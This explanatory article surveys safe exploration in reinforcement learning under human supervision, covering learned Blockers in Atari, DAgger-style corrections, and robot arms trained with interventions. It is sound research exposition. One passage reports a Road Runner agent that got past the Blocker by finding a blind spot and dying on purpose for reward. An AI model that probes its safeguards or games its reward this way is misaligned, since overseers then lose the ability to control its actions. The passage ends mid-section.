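# Safety of real-world exploration when humans must catch mistakes in time

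## What does it mean to learn by trial and error under human watch?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it over time, without being told the right action for each situation. This method has produced programs that play Go and chess at a superhuman level, and engineers now also use it on robots and vehicles. A mistake by a car can kill someone rather than just lose a game, and the common safeguard is a person who watches the machine and steps in when it errs. Whether this safeguard works depends largely on whether the person can step in before the harm occurs.

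### A car that learns to keep its lane

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seat electric Renault Twizy to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The learning system that chooses the actions is called the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For the Twizy, this was the image from a single forward-facing camera, together with the car's speed and steering angle. An action was a steering angle and a target speed. A safety driver sat in the car to take control when the automation erred. The reward was forward speed, added up until the safety driver took over, so the total for a run was the distance the car had covered without help.

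The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Here it was a small neural network that started from random values, so at first the car steered more or less at random. To find a better policy, the agent had to explore, that is, try actions whose results it did not yet know. Kendall and colleagues made it explore by adding random noise to the steering and speed the network proposed, and they had to tune the noise carefully. Even in this very tame setting, large swings took the car into a wider range of situations but were harder for the safety driver to anticipate than milder noise that kept returning to its average.

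The driver took control and ended a training run when the car had left its lane and could no longer recover. A run also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then took about ten seconds to put the car back in the middle of the lane, and the next run began. After 35 runs and 37 minutes, the car needed one intervention on the test route, compared with 34 for a car steering at random and 11 for one driving straight ahead. When the network used a compressed version of the camera image, the car covered the route without intervention after 11 runs and 15 minutes.

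The mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" means that the present state and action fix these probabilities, however the agent got there. To solve the problem is to find the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

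V(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it as assuming that the whole interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, which would give a horizon of one second with steps of that length. That is long enough for staying between two lines, but a danger that takes a minute to develop would barely affect the sum.

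### Learning to avoid a danger

The formula does not rule out any action, and the agent can rely only on the rewards it has already received. As Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Trial without Error*, an agent that has no prior knowledge and learns directly from rewards, with no model of how its environment works, will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. The Twizy, for example, learned to stay in its lane from the times it drove out of it. A huge penalty for crashing does not change this, because the agent receives the penalty only after it crashes.

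The condition "without prior knowledge" matters because engineers try to supply such knowledge. They can let the agent make its worst mistakes in a simulator, or start by training it to imitate a human. Saunders and colleagues thought both methods were useful but that neither was sufficient. Simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent that imitates a careful driver will still sometimes deviate from what that driver would do, and further trial and error can reintroduce dangerous behaviour.

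A better learning algorithm can't solve the problem on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a toy case called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes them. No algorithm can guarantee the right choice, so the missing information has to come from outside. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same point about any action the agent has not yet tried, and adds that real learners can ask someone.

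Much of learning theory assumes that good behaviour later can make up for any error. Plaut and colleagues seem right to object that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They also point out that some standard measures of success compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so even after an irreversible disaster it can get a perfect score as long as it does the best it still can.

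This makes it important to distinguish poor actions from catastrophes, which are outcomes that are unacceptable even once, including during training. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. In the formula, the two differ only in the size of a number. Saunders and colleagues leave it to the human overseer to draw the line, counting as catastrophic whatever that person would not accept under any circumstances. The agent learns from its poor actions, and an overseer who stepped in at every one would end up doing the task for it.

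### Approving, interrupting, correcting

A person can check an agent's action before it runs, while it runs or after it has finished. With approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for the person to allow it. With interruption, the agent acts and the person stops it or takes over when something looks wrong. With correction, the person repairs the result afterwards, or tells the agent what it should have done so it does better next time. The Twizy's safety driver interrupted the car by taking the controls, then corrected the result by driving it back to the middle of the lane.

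Of these, only approval needs the world to wait. The standard theory already assumes a good deal of waiting. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual scheme turn-based. The world stands still until the agent has chosen an action, and the agent then does nothing until it sees the result. This is how chess works, but not traffic. They note that researchers have worked around the problem by, for example, pausing the simulation while the agent chooses or making the choice so fast that the delay hardly matters. When Ramstedt and Pal let the environment advance by one time step while a leading algorithm chose its action, the algorithm performed worse.

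In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) go further and let the agent decide how long to deliberate. Their environment advances at fixed intervals without waiting for the agent. At each tick it applies the action it has received or, if there is none, a fallback, which is typically to do nothing. In their versions of Pac-Man and Tetris, a fast policy keeps acting while a slower planner searches for a better move. The longer the planner takes, the more the game has changed by the time its move is applied.

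Both papers are about how long computers take to think, but a human supervisor is in much the same position as the slow planner, and is even slower. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres every second, even while it waits for someone to approve its next turn. Doing nothing while waiting is safe for a program that asks permission to delete a file, but not for a moving car. Approval is therefore practical mainly where a pause is harmless, as with much computer work, or where someone can control how fast events happen. Saunders and colleagues could have a person block dangerous moves in Atari games because they could slow the games down.

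People grow impatient with approving actions even when it takes only time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including the coding agent Claude Code, and found that experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Some let the agent run for more than forty minutes. The same users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They have replaced step-by-step approval with interruption, which works only if they notice a problem in time to stop it.

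Interruption does not slow events down, so the person must act before the harm occurs. Correction can come an hour later or the next day, provided that someone can repair the damage.

### Speed and reversibility

Which checks are useful therefore depends on how fast a failure causes harm and whether anyone can undo that harm. Everyday life has examples of every combination.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
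|---|---|---|
| Slow | A self-adjusting thermostat lets a bedroom go cold overnight | An automatic watering system gives a houseplant too little water for weeks, and the plant dies |
| Fast | A kitchen robot knocks a plastic cup off the table | A car hits a pedestrian |

Someone can correct the cold bedroom in the morning. Nobody will probably catch the plastic cup in mid-air, but nobody has to. The houseplant leaves plenty of time to intervene, but people may not look at it, or its leaves may droop only when it is too late. The pedestrian is the hard case because approval is too slow and correction comes too late. The only option left is to interrupt the system, and a person may have seconds or only a fraction of a second to do so.

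How quickly a failure unfolds and whether it can be undone depend at least as much on the circumstances as on the action. The Twizy's lane departures were minor, like the failure with the plastic cup, because Kendall and colleagues had set up the test to keep them minor. The car was on a private road at 10 km/h, less than three metres per second, and repositioning it after a drift took ten seconds. The same drift at motorway speed, towards oncoming traffic, would be as fast and irreversible as the collision with the pedestrian. A safety driver's success in the slow test is therefore weak evidence about how they would do in the faster, more dangerous case.

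### Who or what can step in

The obvious supervisor is a person in the vehicle, such as a safety driver with hands near the controls and a direct view of the road. A remote supervisor can do some of the same work through cameras and a data link, and might look after several vehicles, but the link's delay adds to the time the person takes to react.

An automatic device can sometimes catch a mistake before a human does. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA notes that automated systems may in some circumstances detect the threat of a crash and act faster than a driver. In reinforcement learning, a shield does a similar job by allowing only actions from which the agent can still stay safe. Someone has to know which actions those are. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) addresses the case where nobody knows, so the shield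 has to learn from catastrophes as they occur. The paper acknowledges that it can be hard to tell, after a car accident, which earlier action was the root cause.

The remaining possibility is for the learner itself to be cautious. Plaut and colleagues propose an agent that recognises when a situation is unlike anything in its experience and then asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action they would take. They prove that under certain assumptions, including that lessons carry over between similar states, the agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking less and less often. This is appealing because the human no longer has to watch constantly. But in their model the agent receives the mentor's answer before it acts, so the environment is again paused during each question.

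Official terms describe how a person and an automated system divide the work of driving on public roads. When driver assistance needs constant supervision, the person remains the driver even while the system steers and brakes, and must watch the road and catch the system's mistakes. When automation does not need constant supervision, the system drives and watches the road, and the person at most has to be available when it signals for help.

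*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sets out the standard scale, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. NHTSA describes Levels 0 through 2 as "you drive, you monitor". From Level 3 up, the system drives, but at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. Emergency braking does not count as driving automation on this scale because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

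SAE defines the levels of driving automation by the role the designers intended for the person, regardless of what that person actually does. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road while the car holds its own speed is still the driver. According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times. A safety driver in a prototype that its makers hope will one day drive alone has much the same task, but it is harder because the software is unfinished and the test is meant to expose its mistakes.

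## Can a person block every catastrophic action during learning?

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues tried to train agents to play Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe, even while learning. A person watched each agent from its first move and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect; two of the four authors did this work. The method worked fully in two games and partly in a third. They also estimated how many hours of watching a harder task would take, and the number was discouragingly high.

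### How the scheme works

The person sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, they see the state s and the agent's proposed action a. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead and the agent receives the usual reward. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward. The agent can therefore learn that proposing the catastrophic action leads to a penalty without ever carrying it out.

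No person can watch an agent for long enough to do this, because agents that learn with neural networks need millions of frames to master an Atari game. Saunders and colleagues therefore recorded each state, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it. They used these records to train a separate neural network classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it replaces the person.

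A Blocker can make a mistake by letting a catastrophe through or by stopping a harmless action. Letting a catastrophe through is far worse, so the scheme is biased towards blocking. The network scores each proposed action between 0 and 1, and the Blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. The threshold can start very low, which causes many needless blocks, and then rise until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

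### Three games

Atari researchers normally let their agents die millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They also had to choose what the Blocker would do in place of a blocked action.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
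| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

In each game, a person oversaw a new agent for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The game was paused while the Blocker trained, then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker overseeing the agent. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in every game. There was no sign that constant blocking made the games harder to learn, and the agents reached good scores in Pong and Space Invaders.

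The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues tested it with agents of a different design, one that used another learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. The last test is the most convincing, because a Blocker trained on a beginner's mistakes could easily have failed against an agent that went straight for the zone. Still, the zone was a strip at the bottom of the screen, which is very easy to recognise.

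All three catastrophes were also what the study calls locally avoidable, meaning that a correction just beforehand can still prevent them. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the zone. Losing a point is often different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier and a last-moment correction cannot undo it. The overseer only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent and know a move that averted it, whereas preventing lost points would have required playing well.

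Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both locally avoidable catastrophes and ones that are not, and they expect blocking to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones. A small turn of the wheel corrects a car that drifts towards the kerb. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, the mistake was its speed several seconds earlier, and a supervisor who waits until it slides is too late to prevent the accident by blocking an action.

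### The corner of the screen

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. Touching the coyote is the main way to die, and on Level 1 the bird can avoid this simply by running away. But dying at the right moment sends the bird back to repeat part of Level 1, where an agent earns more points than on the harder Level 2. Agents tend to discover this trick and get stuck repeating it. The Blocker therefore had to work against an agent that could gain points by dying.

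An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very rare for most of the training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues saw on video that the bird ran along the top edge of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

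The agent could get past the Blocker without knowing it existed. It tried many actions at random and repeated those that got past the Blocker and earned a high reward. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A test on held-out examples can easily miss such a weakness because those examples were collected before the agent found it.

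Saunders and colleagues spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A good part of the failure therefore came from the overseers' mistakes, even though the game was slowed down and they knew exactly what to look for.

The final rate is fifty times lower than with no oversight, which is excellent by most standards but poor if no catastrophe is acceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* measures success in a way that suits this case, by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If the risk is 0.0001 in every frame, the chance of surviving 10,000 frames is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 100,000 frames is less than one in 20,000.

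Classifiers that filter text have a similar weakness. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a classifier that keeps injuries out of a language model's story continuations. People looked for injuries it missed, and the classifier then trained on what they found. This at least doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but a learning agent can keep searching for days.

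### Why a penalty alone does not work

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could teach agents to avoid catastrophes by themselves, so that the Blocker could eventually be dropped. Their agents received the penalty for a catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. The agents became much safer, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

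The agent might have kept trying to enter the forbidden zone for either of two reasons. It chose its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally have chosen a dangerous one by chance. Or it might have forgotten the danger as it went on learning. To find out, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had learned Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still tried to enter the zone, with learning and randomness each switched on or off.

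| Learning | How the agent picks its action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | At random, following its policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | At random, following its policy's probabilities | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Always the most probable action | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning made matters worse. Switching off learning helped both with and without the randomness. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. This is strong evidence for forgetting, though it comes from a single game.

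Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already explained how this happens. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops encountering it. The danger then rarely appears in the new experiences the network trains on, and nothing keeps its policy from drifting back. In their toy game, a player earns more the higher they stand on a hill but dies if they go over the edge at the top. A standard agent soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began always moving towards the edge.

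Their remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It permanently keeps its examples of danger, and the agent's reward falls when it predicts danger. In the toy game, agents with a fear model eventually stopped dying. In the Atari game Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as before. The fear model needs examples of catastrophes before it can predict them, so it can't prevent every catastrophe during learning.

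Lipton and colleagues also observed a timing problem that matters for human supervisors too. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the fear model sometimes raised the alarm only five moves before the pole fell, too late to correct the cart's course. The runs that went well often had milder warnings earlier on.

The Blocker's training ends before it takes over from the person, so it does not forget what it has learned, but it also does not learn from new failures. The agent could therefore keep using the corner in Road Runner once it had found it. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which would require more hours of human work.

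### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate those hours with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time a person spends watching. The time they need for one observation is t, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for its training. The ratio ρ is the number of all observations divided by the number of catastrophic ones, so it measures how much harmless play the person has to sit through for each useful example. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

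0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s ≈ 4.4 hours

N was small because the danger was so simple, and ρ was small because a beginner blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to stay out, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Had the overseers started with an agent that was already so careful, the sum would have been:

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

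These are 24-hour days, so someone working eight hours a day would need 333 days to teach a network that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

Training a Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions and the person can only label one when the agent attempts it. Yet engineers would want the agent to be as careful as possible before it goes near people, for instance by training it in a simulator first. An agent that learns faster can cause the same problem, since it stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs to learn from.

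Saunders and colleagues argue that even an agent this careful still needs a Blocker, because nobody can be certain its caution will carry over from the old environment to the new one. One attempted catastrophe in 100,000 observations is also far too many if each attempt could kill someone.

The problem arose in the Space Invaders experiment. After the person had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for those barriers would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a video game.

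Compared with watching everything, the Blocker still saved a lot of work. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues reported that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125. (At the stated rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The agent chose an action only once every four frames, which probably explains the difference.)

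Other games would take much more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break. The study assumes that people need at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, which limits how much they can speed up.

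*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives theoretical support for this. It proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it every time. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often, as in the guarantee already mentioned. The amount of human help needed therefore depends heavily on how complicated the dangers are, which fits the gap between Pong and Road Runner.

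The formula also leaves out the condition that the environment must be slow enough for a person to step in, which Saunders and colleagues state separately. In the 0.8 seconds that an overseer took to judge one frame of Pong, a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Even if someone can slow events down, the agent may then learn too slowly to be useful.

### Later Blockers

Saunders and colleagues hoped for Blockers that learn from fewer examples. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) built one in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their agent first learned a model that predicts the result of each action, then used it to plan moves while a person blocked the dangerous ones. In a small grid world where the danger was falling into water, a Blocker trained on 2,000 labelled steps from this agent matched the person's decisions 100%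 of the time, compared with 86% for a Blocker trained on the same number of steps from an ordinary trial-and-error agent.

For the full training runs, Prakash and colleagues used Blockers trained on only 1,000 labelled steps. Their agent caused 7 catastrophes in one grid world and 22 in the one with water, while an ordinary agent with a Blocker caused 54 and 157. The 22 catastrophes occurred even though the Blocker for the water world, with 1,000 steps of planner data, had caught every dangerous action in its test set, probably because the agent later reached situations unlike those in the test. Since a perfect test score didn't guarantee safety on a tiny grid, it probably wouldn't on a road either.

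Another approach removes the need for a person to supervise the agent live. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people explore a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its dangers, such as a cliff edge. A network learned to imitate the arena from recordings of this exploration, and people then rated short clips of behaviour that the network generated, including dangerous behaviour. People spent 160 hours exploring and 10 hours rating. In the cliff version, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining events were falls by the human explorers.

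In the study by Rahtz and colleagues, raters needed about 90 seconds to rate a clip that lasted less than one second. They could take that long because nothing happened while they were thinking.

Newer work has moved to real robots. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict failures a few steps ahead and hand control to a separate recovery policy. On a robot arm, this cut failures that needed human help by 73.1% on average. In simulation, about 880 to 3,400 episodes per million steps still ended in failure. People collected examples of failure by deliberately steering the robot into it by remote control. This solves the shortage of failure examples, and collecting all the demonstrations for a task took no more than an hour. It works well when the failure is a ball rolling out of bounds, but nobody can collect examples of hitting pedestrians this way.

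The recent system most similar to the Blocker predicts when a person will take over. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a robot hand a foot pedal for taking control, and trained a network to predict from each situation whether the operator would be pressing the pedal at the next step. The prediction discourages the robot from entering risky situations but does not block any actions. On a drawer-pulling task, it reduced the share of steps under human control by 84%, and the finished policies succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on five tasks. Yin and colleagues used a single operator and one training run per task, and they warn that the network learns that operator's habits and sense of danger. A more cautious operator might need a recalibrated system.

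Some systems now make most of the interventions themselves, but mainly to rescue a robot that has stopped making progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the share of steps with human intervention from 34.3% to 14.6%, and its stated target is behaviour that is safe but makes no progress. A successor system, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reduced the share to 0.77% across five tasks, but kept the human override outside the learned system as a separate safety measure.

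## How do robots and cars learn from human corrections?

A Blocker learns only which actions to stop. A person who takes over the controls also shows what the agent should have done, and the agent can learn from that directly. Robot arms have learned to plug in computer memory and assemble furniture this way, often within a couple of hours. But their mistakes did little harm and somebody could always put the objects back, and the method may depend on that.

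### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

The simplest way to teach a robot from human behaviour is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task, a computer records each state and the person's action, and a network learns to predict the action from the state. The network therefore trains only on states that a competent person reaches. Once a car driven by the network drifts a little towards the kerb, it is in a state the expert never visited, and the network's next action is likely to be worse.

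Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a network trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, T is 100. With an ε of 0.001, the network could make 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if one error did not lead to the next.

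Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the network trains on the recording.
2. The network takes control, and a computer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier data, the network trains again on everything, and the process returns to step 2.

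The network now learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the total cost of one of the resulting policies exceeds the expert's by at most roughly u × T × ε, where ε is now the error of the best policy on all the collected data, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

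The factor u matters for safety because, even in theory, DAgger's advantage over behavioural cloning depends on the expert still being able to repair mistakes. If the expert can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u is small and mistakes no longer compound. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again, no better than for behavioural cloning.

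### Letting the person decide when to take over

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, including a kart race with a human expert. DAgger is awkward to use in a real car because the expert turns a steering wheel that may have no effect while a half-trained network drives. It can also switch control between the expert and the network at random, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers experience this as a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect.

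In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the network drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control when they choose. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries become new training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a simulated road. The expert could see the simulation and steered with a second set of controls, while a safety driver monitored the car. The network started with 10,000 examples of human driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds of corrections. In the final test, it had no collisions or road departures. A network trained by ordinary DAgger had one of each, and one trained by behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little test data for firm conclusions.

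The takeovers also provided a warning signal. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the expert stepped in. They used the average disagreement in the later takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the car crashed 12 times as often when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when disagreement was below it.

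The method's main limitation, given in a footnote in the study, is that it is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

### Using the intervention as a penalty

People can often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well, and a person who intervenes late may demonstrate something not worth copying. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns emergency braking when it should have learned to avoid the situation.

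RLIF, or "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", learns from when a person intervenes. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, and it looks for a policy that leads to the fewest interventions. The person can still take over for a few steps, but the agent does not have to treat their actions as ideal.

In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from an artificial overseer whose own walking scored about 20% of the reference level. The walker scored 103% when trained with RLIF and 12% with HG-DAgger. When the overseer intervened at random moments, the RLIF score fell to 19%. RLIF therefore doesn't need an overseer who is good at the task, as long as the overseer intervenes at the right time.

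Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm took 20 minutes, including resets, to learn to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and then succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. The researchers leave the safety of such exploration to future work.

The Twizy had already learned from a similar signal, since its reward ended when the safety driver took over. Sometimes the safety driver took over because another driver wanted to use the road, not because the car had driven badly, so Kendall and colleagues let the safety driver delete such a run and restore the network to its earlier state. They also foresaw that a better agent would cause fewer interventions and so have less to learn from. Similarly, careful Atari agents gave the Blocker too few examples.

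Wayve, the company behind the experiment, soon made imitation central to its work. According to the thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the company showed a year later that a network could handle complex urban driving after learning from human drivers.

### Robot arms that learned from corrections

The most convincing results come from robot arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) presents a system named HIL-SERL. People first give 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while an operator with a 3D mouse takes over whenever it gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. A classifier uses the camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. The operator's corrections are stored with the demonstrations, and the learning algorithm draws half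 of its training examples from this combined set.

The robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory stick into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and mounting a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The operator intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end of training. Every finished policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Imitation methods, mostly HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

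The corrections were essential for some of these tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20, the robot inserted the memory stick in 48% of attempts and never succeeded at the dashboard task. It still learned to flip an object in a pan every time without corrections.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used human corrections to train a much larger model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. For the boxes, it made 600 attempts on its own and 360 with an operator who could step in. The company then trained the model on the results and repeated the cycle.

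Practice more than doubled the robots' hourly successes at making espresso and handling difficult laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the difficult laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues report that corrections help with large mistakes, but that even expert operators intervene inconsistently and can't teach subtle things such as overall speed. In a separate test, the robot learned without any corrections to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded in 97% of attempts.

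Two methods from 2026 aim to learn more from each correction. *BEE* (2026) keeps its policy close to the human's action in parts of a movement where corrections agree and gives it more freedom where they differ. It averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. It also needed the least human intervention on the real tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) similarly uses human actions to shape the agent's estimates of which actions are good. It follows the pattern of HIL-SERL, with 20 demonstrations and then corrections by 3D mouse, on five real tasks that include precision assembly and handling soft objects.

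### What a failure cost

In all the experiments with full descriptions, somebody had made failure cheap before the learning began.

| System | Typical failure | What kept it mild | Who reset the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twizy, 2018 | The car drifts out of its lane | A private road and a limit of 10 km/h | The safety driver |
| HG-DAgger car, 2018 | The car hits a simulated obstacle | Nothing solid to hit, and a safety driver | The expert, by steering back |
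| HIL-SERL arms, 2024 | A memory stick tilts in the gripper, or a Jenga tower falls | A controller that limits contact forces in assembly tasks | A programmed arm movement or a person |
| π∗0.6 arms, 2025 | The robot spills coffee or runs out of time | Fixed arms that handle everyday objects | A person |

Much of the safety in HIL-SERL came from outside the learning process. During assembly tasks, the arm gave way like a spring when it met resistance, and a fast inner control loop limited how hard it could push. The agent could therefore try random movements next to a motherboard without breaking it, even if the operator was slow to react.

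HIL-SERL also included a task that was too fast for a person to correct, knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues (2024) considered live corrections impractical and gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead. After 75 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 100 test trials. Robots can therefore learn fast skills on real hardware, but this one learned from its failures without anyone stepping in to prevent them, which was acceptable because someone could rebuild the tower.

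A perfect score on such a test is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a robot succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 3% failure rate is excellent for inserting memory sticks, but a car that failed in 3% of left turns would crash within days.

The results therefore carry over well to other slow tasks, even delicate ones, where mistakes do little harm, but poorly to tasks where failures are fast or irreversible. The agent needs many examples of mistakes and recoveries, so someone must be able to let it fail, or nearly fail, hundreds of times. In the HG-DAgger experiment, the researchers handled real dangers differently from simulated ones, stopping the test when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

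### The second before the takeover

Slow reactions allow accidents and also corrupt the training data. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and its operator needs one second to notice a mistake and take over, the robot carries out ten more actions before the operator has control. In the recording, these look like actions that the operator watched and accepted, even though they include the mistake or its immediate consequences.

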